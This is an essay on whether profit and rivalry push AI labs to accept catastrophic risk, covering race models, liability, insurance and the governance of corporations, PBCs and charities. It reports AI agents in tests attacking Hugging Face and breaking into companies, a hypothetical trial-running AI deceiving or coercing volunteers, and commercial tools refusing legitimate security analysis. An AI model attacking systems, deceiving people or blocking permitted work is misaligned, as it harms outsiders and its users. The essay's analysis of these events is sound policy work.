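Small owners, such as people with shares in a pension fund, should want almost the same limit as society. The calculation is hardly believable for the large owners, because the $10 million figure comes from what people pay to avoid small risks and does not show what a billionaire would want in return for a large one. The thousand large owners would gain $2 billion each on average, and few people that rich would accept even a 5 per cent chance of death for another $2 billion. If they would accept 2 per cent, they too are close to society's limit, and the simple version of premise 2 fails for extinction.

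Fudenberg and Koh found something similar in a model of firms that care only about profit, where a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. If the danger grows quickly once capability passes the safety threshold, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace without government intervention. If it grows slowly, they race. The points at which their behaviour changes depend on profits, how heavily the firms discount the future and how fast safety research advances, but not on how many people would die. A risk too small to make the firms slow down could therefore still be much too high for everyone else.

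Supporters of premise 2 have three replies. The first is that the people who run labs are unusually optimistic, because the pessimists chose not to start one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses this kind of selection. In its model, several people who want only the common good can each launch a project alone. Each estimates the project's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project is harmful by an amount equal to the typical error, one person acting alone would launch it 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about half, and with ten it is 82 per cent. The most optimistic person's estimate determines whether the project goes ahead, even though nobody is selfish and the estimates are not biased on average. The paper mentions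 Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, as many others could have done. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

This fits the labs only in part. Some of the highest published estimates of extinction risk come from people who work at them, which is the opposite of what selection for low estimates would produce. People at the labs may instead be optimistic about themselves. A founder can believe that AGI is very dangerous but safer in his hands than in a rival's, as Altman suggested in 2015 when he hoped that someone other than Google would develop it first. The model fits that case less well, because it assumes that the project is worth the same whoever carries it out.

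Others doubt the curse more generally. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history does not clearly favour their remedy of acting alone less often. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, noted that institutions often make the curse harmless. A researcher who is too hopeful about a new malaria drug does little damage, because years of trials will expose its side effects. He thought the curse matters most for rare disasters, areas with little regulation and new technologies, and gave future AI as an example of all three.

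The second reply is that the rewards are personal and arrive soon, while one person's effect on the danger is small. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* imagines someone choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human one for $10,000. This person believes that such systems are slowly taking power away from humanity, and cares about it, but chooses the AI to save $9,900 because one purchase makes so little difference. An engineer at a lab is in much the same position. If she resigns, she may give up shares worth millions, and the lab will hire someone else.

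The risk a person would accept also depends on age. Suppose AGI would add 20 years to everyone's life if it did not cause extinction. A founder with 20 years left breaks even, in expected years of life, at a 50 per cent chance of extinction, while a child with 75 years left breaks even at about 21 per cent. This problem is not specific to companies, because the elderly head of a charity or a government could make the same calculation.

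The third reply is that many disasters would not kill the person who decides to risk them. At $1 million a life, a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would cost $800 trillion, so society should accept the risk only if the chance is below about 11 per cent. Each owner would have a one-in-ten chance of dying in it, so an owner who would accept a 2 per cent chance of his own death would accept a 20 per cent chance of the catastrophe, nearly twice society's limit. Most such disasters would not be existential, so the reply supports premise 2 mainly for lesser catastrophes. It also covers one existential case, in which humanity permanently loses control of its future while the people who caused this live on in comfort.

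### Whether the fault lies in profit or in rivalry

Even owners who fear for their own lives may race to build AGI. Suppose that each of five labs adds 2 percentage points to the chance of extinction, and that each founder would accept 3 points for the prospect of winning. All five join, and together they create a 10 per cent risk that none of them would have chosen. A founder who stayed out would still face the 8 per cent created by the others. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues found that firms may keep racing for this reason even after the expected value of AGI has turned negative. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so, and finds that a worse shared catastrophe makes the region larger.

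That conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that a high enough hazard makes firms slow down. The models differ over whether holding back helps. Fudenberg and Koh's firms share the market and can pause together, so if one holds back, it can lead the other to do the same. In the suicide region, the winner takes nearly everything, and a firm that holds back may suffer the catastrophe anyway.

The five founders' reasoning doesn't depend on shareholders. Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include any, and its teams cut precautions because they don't want to lose to a rival. States may behave the same way, although a government is responsible for its citizens' lives and so has far more to lose than a company. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind a rival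 was unacceptable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing serves a state's own interest. The usual argument for racing is that each state does better by racing whatever the other does, but this leaves out the dangers of haste and the chance that one state's racing provokes the other's. Officials might accept this objection and slow down, but so might the heads of companies.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how rivalry affects three labs during the period between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms the best human scientists. When the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three labs jointly, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1 per cent. The rule ignores every loss outside the labs,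 so in this model self-interested companies would choose to go much more slowly if none of them could get ahead. The figures are only illustrative, because the 75 per cent comes from a published scenario and Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would devote half their computing power to research.

The profit motive can lead a company to accept too much risk even without competition. In the example, a company with no rivals would reject the $100 billion safety programme because it would count only $30 billion of the benefit. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepted that companies may have some profit motive for safety if customers or regulators demand it, but thought fierce competition could distort their judgement of what safety is worth.

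Profit also affects how much a lab minds losing, because its investors earn little from a rival's success. In the formula *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), teams with no enmity (*e* = 0) take every precaution, however many teams there are. A charity that cared only about the outcome for humanity would have an enmity close to zero towards any rival it trusted. OpenAI tried to commit itself to that attitude by promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it. But the formula assumes that all teams share the same enmity, so it does not show that one charity among hostile companies would make the race safe. A charity that distrusts its rivals could also race as hard as they do.

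If the main problem is that owners ignore other people's losses, the remedy belongs inside each company. A governing body that counted those losses would approve the safety programme, and it would be useful even at a lab with no competitors. If the main problem is rivalry, such a body can do much less, because its lab may lose the race. Rules that bind every lab would then do more, as would having fewer competitors. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of labs and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. She and her co-authors also found that a public project designed for safety could encourage private labs to be more careful.

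Because of the unilateralist's curse, a lab's governing body should include some people who would not have started the lab, since founders and early staff are likely to share the same optimism. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that if four people can each start a project alone, each should go ahead only if the project looks good by a margin as large as the typical error. Conversely, if several bodies can each veto a release, the most pessimistic one decides, and good projects will sometimes be blocked.

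## How commercial pressure can make a company careful

Defenders of commercial structures reject premise 4 because they expect a careless lab to lose customers and staff, and to lose lawsuits. Anthropic took this position in the prospectus for its 2026 stock-market listing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*, the company told investors that building trustworthy and secure AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it".

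### What customers pay for

A business that lets an AI model handle its accounts or write its software needs to know what the model will do, because a model that deletes a database or quotes the wrong price costs the business money at once. Aikido Security found that 76 per cent of the organisations it polled had stopped, restricted or rolled back AI projects in the past year, according to ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects*. Aikido sells security software and gains from worries about AI, but its finding suggests that buyers act on those worries.

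Large customers can also make demands. More than 1,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A customer of that size can test a model thoroughly before buying it and move to a rival if the model disappoints. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI largely to its early focus on business customers.

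This pressure works on faults that customers can see. Suppose one model makes a mistake in 1 per cent of tasks and another in 2 per cent. A firm that runs 10,000 tasks on each will count about 100 mistakes and 200, and will know which to buy. Suppose also that one lab has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and another has a 1 per cent chance. The safer lab has a 99.5 per cent chance of going five years without a catastrophe, and the more dangerous one has a 95.1 per cent chance. Customers will most likely see no catastrophe from either lab, although one is ten times as likely to cause one in any given year.

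Customers will pay for one kind of safety, which means fewer errors, less misuse and more predictable behaviour, because they benefit from it themselves. A second kind lowers the chance of a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. Customers can't observe it, and it earns the lab nothing in a normal quarter. Anthropic told investors that its safety work is "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company also said that about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July 2026, but that figure does not separate the two kinds.

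Some safety research also makes products more valuable. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind looked for a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a system's behavior, asked which was better, and trained the system to do more of what people preferred. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to language models. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then used the method to build ChatGPT.

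Defenders can fairly cite this as a case where commercial demand paid for safety work. But the method rewards whatever a human judge approves of, so it is weakest when a system knows more than its judges and could mislead them. That problem is central to the fear of losing control of AI, though customers rarely run into it with today's products.

A safeguard can also drive customers away. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that when engineers at Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, commercial AI tools refused to process the code because they could not tell an investigation from an attack. The company turned to a Chinese model that it could run on its own systems. A lab that worries about sales has a reason to loosen such a safeguard, even one that would stop a real attacker.

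The same incident showed that the safety customers pay for may be absent where the danger is greatest, in internal tests. Customers can inspect the released product but not those tests. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test with reduced restrictions. According to ITPro's *After OpenAI-Hugging Face, how do IT leaders need to change* (2026), Anthropic admitted soon afterwards that its own agents had broken into companies during tests, and explained that they had run without the standard safeguards of its released products.

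### Reputation and staff

A serious accident could ruin a lab's valuable reputation. That risk should make its managers careful even where customers cannot check their work. But labs share part of their reputation. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving anyone's frontier AI could damage the whole industry and provoke "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each lab therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but a careless lab bears only part of the damage it does to the industry's reputation.

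Skilled researchers are scarce, and many of them care about safety, so a lab with a bad safety record may struggle to hire. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned, complained that safety had lost out to products, and joined Anthropic. Departures like his deprive a lab of expertise and embarrass it in public, but they also leave fewer people inside to object to later decisions.

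A good reputation does not protect the researchers it attracts from commercial pressure. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and later resigned. According to The State of AI, a website that retold his Wall Street Journal interview, he said the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. This is only one person's account, but any lab with close rivals would face the same difficulty.

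### Making labs pay for near misses

A lab can be liable to people who are not its customers. Its terms of service can limit what it owes customers, as Mint reports Anthropic's do, but a stranger whose computers its agents attack has not agreed to those terms. The threat of lawsuits should therefore protect outsiders too, although Shavell showed that it weakens once the harm exceeds the company's assets.

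Some catastrophes would leave nobody able to pay damages or to sue for them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed that courts charge for that risk earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could plausibly have been far worse. In his example, a system running a clinical trial fails to recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Ordinary damages would compensate them for their illness. Weil would add punitive damages for the risk that such a system could have done something much worse, even without the human malice or recklessness that US courts normally require.

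In simplified form, let *r* be the chance that a system causes a catastrophe with loss *L*, and *m* the chance that it first causes a near miss that reaches a court. The lab faces the right expected cost if the punitive damages are

*D* = *r* × *L* ÷ *m*.

The table uses the conservative loss of $8,000 trillion for all living people.

| Chance of catastrophe | Damages if a near miss has a 1 in 2 chance | Damages if a near miss has a 1 in 100 chance |
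|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $16 billion | $800 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $160 billion | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $16 trillion | $800 trillion |

Investors most recently valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, so it could pay only the smaller awards. The proposal works best for small risks with frequent warnings. At the probabilities that many AI researchers estimate, or where a disaster might come without warning, the company's limited assets again limit its effect. Weil also proposed compulsory liability insurance, which would help only as far as insurers were willing to cover the awards.

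Under Weil's plan, a judge would also have to estimate the chance of an event that did not happen, and published forecasts differ more than a hundredfold. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. An award of billions for a handful of sick volunteers would far exceed that ratio, so the plan would probably need legislation and a new reading of the constitutional limit. Large awards would give labs a strong reason to hide near misses, which is a practical worry because Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, five days before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible.

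The attack shows how liability works without such a rule. Instead of suing, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for research on defences. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. The computing power would have cost less than 0.1 per cent of the $130 billion OpenAI later reported on its balance sheet. Weil's damages would give a victim like Delangue a much stronger reason to sue. California did sue OpenAI, but a state government's decision to sue depends on politics as well as on the harm.

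### What insurers will cover

An insurer that would have to pay for a company's accident has a reason to make the company careful. Suppose it covers a $1 billion loss with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. It must charge about $10 million to break even. If a $3 million safety measure would halve the chance, the insurer expects to pay out $5 million less. It can offer the company a $4 million discount for adopting the measure, and each gains $1 million. The insurer's experts can also inspect things that the company's customers or a court would not understand.

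This works only for losses the insurer has agreed to cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that insurers were unwilling to cover the full range of AI companies' possible losses. OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. It had also discussed setting up its own insurance company, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek account of the same report. A company that insures itself still has a reason to avoid ordinary losses, but no outside insurer inspects it.

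Low coverage limits also weaken a lab's incentive to be careful. An insurer that covers a lab for $300 million bases the premium on the chance of a loss that large, so the premium is the same whether the worst case would cost the world $1 billion or $800 trillion.

Some insurers are removing AI cover from ordinary policies while others sell new policies for it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, issued clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies through the Lloyd's market that pay out when a chatbot or similar tool performs badly. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares this with cyber insurance. Insurers first found that old policies covered hacking without mentioning it, then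 excluded it, and finally sold separate cover. If AI insurance develops in the same way, insurers could become useful in supervising the kinds of errors that businesses already worry about.

Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. But Anthropic did concede, as supporters of premise 4 had been saying, that insurance is weakest for the disasters that matter most to the argument.

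### Regulators and the companies that provoke them

A careless company may provoke rules that cost it more than taking care would have, and managers who expect this will take precautions before any law requires them to. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposed also rewarding careful labs. Government would authorise and oversee competing private bodies that inspect labs that volunteer, and a lab that met their standard would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The plan gives up some of the pressure from lawsuits in return for inspection, so its value depends on how strict the inspectors are. Ball acknowledged that they might lower their standards to attract labs, and he tried to guard against this.

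The threat of regulation makes companies more careful only if they believe in it and have no easier way to avoid it. Within two weeks of the disclosure of the July attack, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to develop open-source AI for defence. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that many of them also signed a letter urging the US government not to ban models that anyone can download, which OpenAI and Google signed later and Anthropic did not. Some signatories may have been right that open models help defenders, but the episode still shows that companies can respond to the risk of regulation by lobbying as well as by taking more care. President Trump called the lab chiefs' later warnings about AI "a hoax", which makes strict federal rules look less likely.

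### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described how these pressures could spread through the industry. A lab that is careful and still succeeds commercially shows that others could do the same, and its rivals' staff and customers then ask why those rivals don't. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he called this the race to the top, which he described as "setting things up so that all of us can be the good guy". Once rivals copy a practice, the first lab loses its advantage and has to find a better practice. His example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which Anthropic pursued when it had no commercial use and which other labs then took up.

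Anthropic has shown that a lab can warn about AI and still make money. Investors paid $81 billion for its shares in November 2026, in the largest public offering ever, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Axios had expected that Anthropic's duty to balance profit with a public benefit might put some investors off. But Anthropic's sales owe much to a popular coding tool, so they are weak evidence that buyers reward precautions against catastrophe.

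There is better evidence that written policies spread. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, Google DeepMind with a similar framework in May 2024 and Meta in early 2025. System cards, which are reports on a model's tests and known dangers, spread from lab to lab in much the same way. This history supports Ball's expectation that the practices of leading firms will become a benchmark for others.

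Government pressure also contributed. The British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The copying was uneven. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 several weeks before its model card, and xAI first released Grok 4 without one.

Competition can also reverse a race to the top. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A lab can easily copy a rival's safety framework, but holding back a profitable model means losing revenue. Anthropic told investors that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

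### OpenAI's sales after the Hugging Face attack

If the market punishes recklessness, OpenAI should have lost customers or money because of the July attack. OpenAI is a private company, so the available figures are unaudited and come mostly from leaks, investor presentations and its own statements.

OpenAI's revenue rose to $10 billion in July to September, the quarter of the attack, nearly 50 per cent more than in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which relied on one unnamed person. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, slightly more than before, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the annual pace of its business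 sales doubled over the quarter.

In October the press cut its estimate of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is current sales projected over a full year, from about $70 billion to $50 billion. The change corrected the estimate and did not reflect a fall in sales. Investors had added 70 per cent growth to an August estimate of $40 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?*. Quarterly revenue of $10 billion amounts to $40 billion a year, so a pace near $50 billion at the end of a fast-growing quarter is plausible.

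Growth then stopped. Annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below OpenAI's internal target. OpenAI also cut its fundraising goal from about $30 billion to $20 billion, according to Gupta, in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, and lowered its target valuation. People familiar with the company blamed the weak reception of its model GPT-6.2, and investors worried about its heavy losses. Neither Forlini nor the Hindustan Times account of the slowdown mentioned the attack. But GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November, so its reception can hardly explain the stall in the previous seven weeks.

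We can't tell from these figures what the attack cost. Sales might have grown faster without it, and the popular GPT-6 model OpenAI launched in September could have hidden some losses. Customers who wanted a lab with a clean record also had trouble finding one, since Anthropic's agents had broken into companies too. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140 per cent to about 47 per cent over the same period, but the timing alone doesn't show that its break-ins were the cause.

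TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident* reports that security experts told companies to limit what AI agents can reach, watch their behaviour and make sure that staff can shut them down. These measures are sensible, and demand for them may lead labs to build agents that are easier to stop. But they protect the buyer's own systems and do not address how a lab tests its next model.

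The market's mild response was fair given the harm done in July, because the attack did limited damage and OpenAI's customers were not the victims. But the attack worried safety researchers mainly because a more capable system might escape in the same way and do far more damage, and no customer had a reason of its own to penalize OpenAI for that risk.

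## What it takes for a governing body to overrule profit

Supporters of the argument want a governing body to guard against dangers that customers ignore, but a safety mandate doesn't guarantee that the body can stop anything. The power to overrule profit has seven parts.

1. Permission to forgo profit: the law lets the body choose a less profitable course for the sake of safety.
2. A duty to do so: in some cases the law obliges the body to choose that course, whatever its members would prefer.
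3. Control over who sits on the board: people who care about the mission appoint and remove the directors, and people who want the profit cannot.
4. Authority to halt a particular training run or release: the body can stop one specific action in time, without having to replace anyone first.
5. Independent information: the body hears about dangers from someone other than the managers whose decision it is judging.
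6. Legal standing: someone who wants the duty enforced has the right to bring a case in court.
7. The ability to survive using the power: after the body says no, the lab keeps the staff, money and computers it needs, and the members keep their seats.

Which parts of a governance structure matter most depends on the directors. Careful directors need permission to put safety before profit, the information and authority to do it, and a company that won't collapse afterwards. They don't need a court to force them. Directors who would rather take the money won't use that permission, and only an enforceable duty or someone with the power to replace them will change what they do.

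Suppose a model is ready for release, the lab's staff put the chance of a severe failure at 3 per cent, and a rival launches next week. Four more weeks of work would cut the chance to 1 per cent but cost the lab $2 billion in profit. A severe failure would cost the lab $20 billion and other people $500 billion. Waiting therefore saves the lab an expected $400 million (2 per cent of $20 billion), much less than the $2 billion it gives up, so the owners should want to release now. The public should want the delay, because it saves everyone else an expected $10 billion.

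### An ordinary corporation

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the board directs the company's business, so it can order the chief executive to hold the model back. Under the business judgment rule, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains, courts do not second-guess decisions that directors make with care and without a conflict of interest. If the directors said that a severe failure would bring lawsuits and drive customers away, the court would almost certainly accept the delay, even if the company's own accountants thought the delay would cost more than it saved.

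Directors must connect the decision to some benefit for shareholders, however distant. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the directors of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, defended a measure that restricted eBay, a minority shareholder, by saying that it protected the site's public-service culture. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck the measure down. A lab's directors can hold back a model for humanity's sake, but they would be wise to explain how doing so benefits shareholders, for example by protecting the company's reputation.

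The business judgment rule also protects directors who read the 3 per cent estimate, discuss it and launch anyway. Delaware does expect directors to monitor their companies. After contaminated Blue Bell ice cream killed three people in 2015, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue directors for failing to set up a system for hearing about food safety. A lab's board that never asked for test results might face a similar suit. But the court required directors only to make an honest effort to stay informed, not to choose the safer course.

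Under section 141(k), a majority of shareholders can usually remove directors without giving a reason, so a board that kept giving up profit could expect to lose its seats. Even a board with the votes to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to make the dismissal last. In November 2026 Jensen Huang lost his job as head of the chipmaker Nvidia and soon returned. *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up*, a column in Mint, judged that Nvidia's directors had lost credibility as quickly as OpenAI's did in 2023.

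Directors have least freedom when somebody offers to buy the company. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press article, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis discussed Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. He said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police the public square, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. This is slightly too strict, because Delaware directors who have not put a company up for sale can often refuse a bid on the ground that the company will be worth more later, though Twitter's directors would have found that hard to argue against their own advisers. At a frontier lab, one sale to a less careful buyer could undo years of careful decisions.

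### A public benefit corporation

Gadinis argued that the public benefit corporation (PBC) exists to avoid Twitter's predicament. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have weighed the sale's effect on public debate against Musk's price, under the duty to balance in section 365(a) of the Delaware Code. A PBC's directors can likewise hold back the model and say openly that they are doing so to protect strangers.

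But the directors can also release the model. Section 365(b) treats their duty as fulfilled if the decision is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of it. A Twitter board that carefully considered public debate and then took the $44 billion would have passed that test, as would a lab's board that carefully considered the 3 per cent and then launched.

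Lawyers disagree about how much this form adds. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, argued in 80,000 Hours' *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)* that PBC directors must still balance the mission against investors' financial interests, even if the shareholder who appointed them wants the mission to come first. Investors could sue directors who ignored those interests. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* emphasises that courts would rarely interfere, and reports that some scholars find the PBC nearly redundant because the business judgment rule already protects ordinary directors who consider other people. Both can be right, because Whitmer is describing the directors' duty and the scholars are describing the test a court applies to it. A four-week delay that costs $2 billion and spares other people $10 billion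 would easily pass that test. Whitmer's worry is more serious when a board decides never to sell the model, or to shut the lab, because investors would be left with little or nothing, and existential risk might require a decision that drastic.

Enforcement is weak. Under section 367, shareholders can sue over the balance only if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a company listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. Shareholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary corporation need no minimum holding, according to an open legal casebook on H2O. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2 per cent would cost $25 billion. If a company of that size were listed, small investors could pool $2 million in shares to sue. A stock-market listing therefore makes the duty much cheaper to enforce, which critics of listings tend to overlook.

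Shareholders are still the only people who can sue, and they would profit from a risky release. Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance is also not bad faith or disloyalty unless there is a conflict of interest or the company's certificate provides otherwise, which allows a company to excuse its directors from paying damages. Whitmer said in May 2025 that he knew of no reported case in which a shareholder had successfully enforced a PBC's mission. Section 366 requires a statement on the public benefit only every two years, lets the board choose the standards, and doesn't oblige the company to show the statement to anyone but shareholders. A plaintiff would therefore not learn of the 3 per cent estimate before next week's launch.

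A PBC can also become an ordinary corporation. Until 2020, Delaware required the holders of two-thirds of the shares to approve this change. The legislature then repealed that rule, and the current section 363 deals only with mergers involving nonprofits. Under the general rule in section 242, which now applies, the board proposes an amendment to the certificate and a majority of the voting shares must approve it, unless the certificate sets a higher bar. Because the board must propose the amendment, whoever controls the board can block it. Control of the board seats therefore protects the mission better than the PBC statute does.

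### A charity

A charity's directors have no shareholders whose interests they must weigh against its purpose. If that purpose is to make AGI benefit humanity, the $2 billion matters only as a means to that end, and directors who released the model just for the money would breach their duty. But they could still argue for releasing it because the rival is less careful and falling behind would leave AGI in worse hands. If they honestly believed this and had looked into it, a court would probably defer to them, because courts give charity directors much of the latitude they give company directors.

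The main strength of charity law is that a state attorney general can enforce the duty. An attorney general needs no minimum shareholding, has no stake in the profits and can demand documents. Private people have much more trouble enforcing it. Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot* noted that even Musk, who provided much of OpenAI's early funding, might lack standing to challenge its conversion, while the attorneys general of California and Delaware almost certainly had it. But an attorney general has many other duties, answers to voters, and will usually hear of a dangerous release only after it has happened.

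Whether a charity can stop the release itself depends on how it holds the business. According to Whitmer, a charity that manages the business directly can cancel the launch, while one that only elects a PBC's directors has to hope that they will cancel it. If it replaces them, the new directors have the same duty to balance. A separate agreement can provide the power to stop a release, as OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general did for its Safety and Security Committee. Without one, a charity that controls a PBC would probably need more than a week to change the decision.

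The table applies all seven parts to the three forms, before any special agreements.

| Part of override power | Ordinary corporation | Delaware PBC | Charity running the lab itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to forgo profit | Wide, if directors can name a benefit to shareholders | Wide, and directors can say it is for others | Full, within its purpose |
| Duty to do so | None | Only a duty to balance | Yes, where profit conflicts with its purpose |
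| Control over the board | Shareholders | Shareholders | Usually the existing directors |
| Authority to halt a release | The board | The board | The board |
| Independent information | What the board arranges | What the board arranges | What the board arranges |
| Standing to enforce | Shareholders | Shareholders above the threshold | Directors and the attorney general |
| Surviving a refusal | Needs investors, staff and suppliers | Needs investors, staff and suppliers | Needs donors, staff and suppliers |

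None of the three forms supplies independent information. A director of a Delaware corporation can inspect its records under section 220(d), but won't know to ask for the results of a test they have never heard of. Outside experts can help. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will assess its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six there for four months to check, among other things, whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but complained that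 Altman had promised them the same access as employees. Limits on publication would matter less to a governing body if it received the full reports.

### How a mission gives way

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes the phrase "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how listed companies shed social commitments even when their shareholders share them. Suppose a bidder offers a premium for a clean company and plans to recover the money by polluting. A woman with 100 shares would gain $500 by selling. She would give up $10,000 to prevent the pollution, but her shares have perhaps a one in a million chance of deciding the outcome, so refusing to sell is worth only one cent to her. She and the other shareholders sell. Directors who want to keep control expect this and start polluting before any bidder arrives. Many of them also believe,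 mistakenly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires it.

Hart and Zingales suggested writing the commitment into the company's charter, giving some shares extra votes, or setting up a board like a charitable foundation's, all of which take power away from ordinary shareholders. The Harvard chapter, published in 2025, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic did much the same and so guarded against the wrong people. Neither company was listed at the time or had many dispersed shareholders waiting for a takeover bid, and the pressure came from people the labs could not do without.

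A frontier lab needs scarce researchers and enormous computing power. A young lab has too little cash for them, and banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it pays partly in shares. The chapter calls the staff and suppliers paid this way "superstakeholders". An engineer on a salary alone gains little if the company doubles in value and may lose her job if it fails, so she prefers stability. Shares give her much more to gain from a gamble. A February 2024 sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Venture capitalists also push for risk, because they expect one or two great successes to pay for many failures.

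Superstakeholders also have more leverage than shareholders. A shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell or sue, but researchers can leave together, and a cloud provider can cut off access to its computers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, staff threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and he was back within days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him and owed no duty to any investor, yet most of the directors who dismissed him lost their seats.

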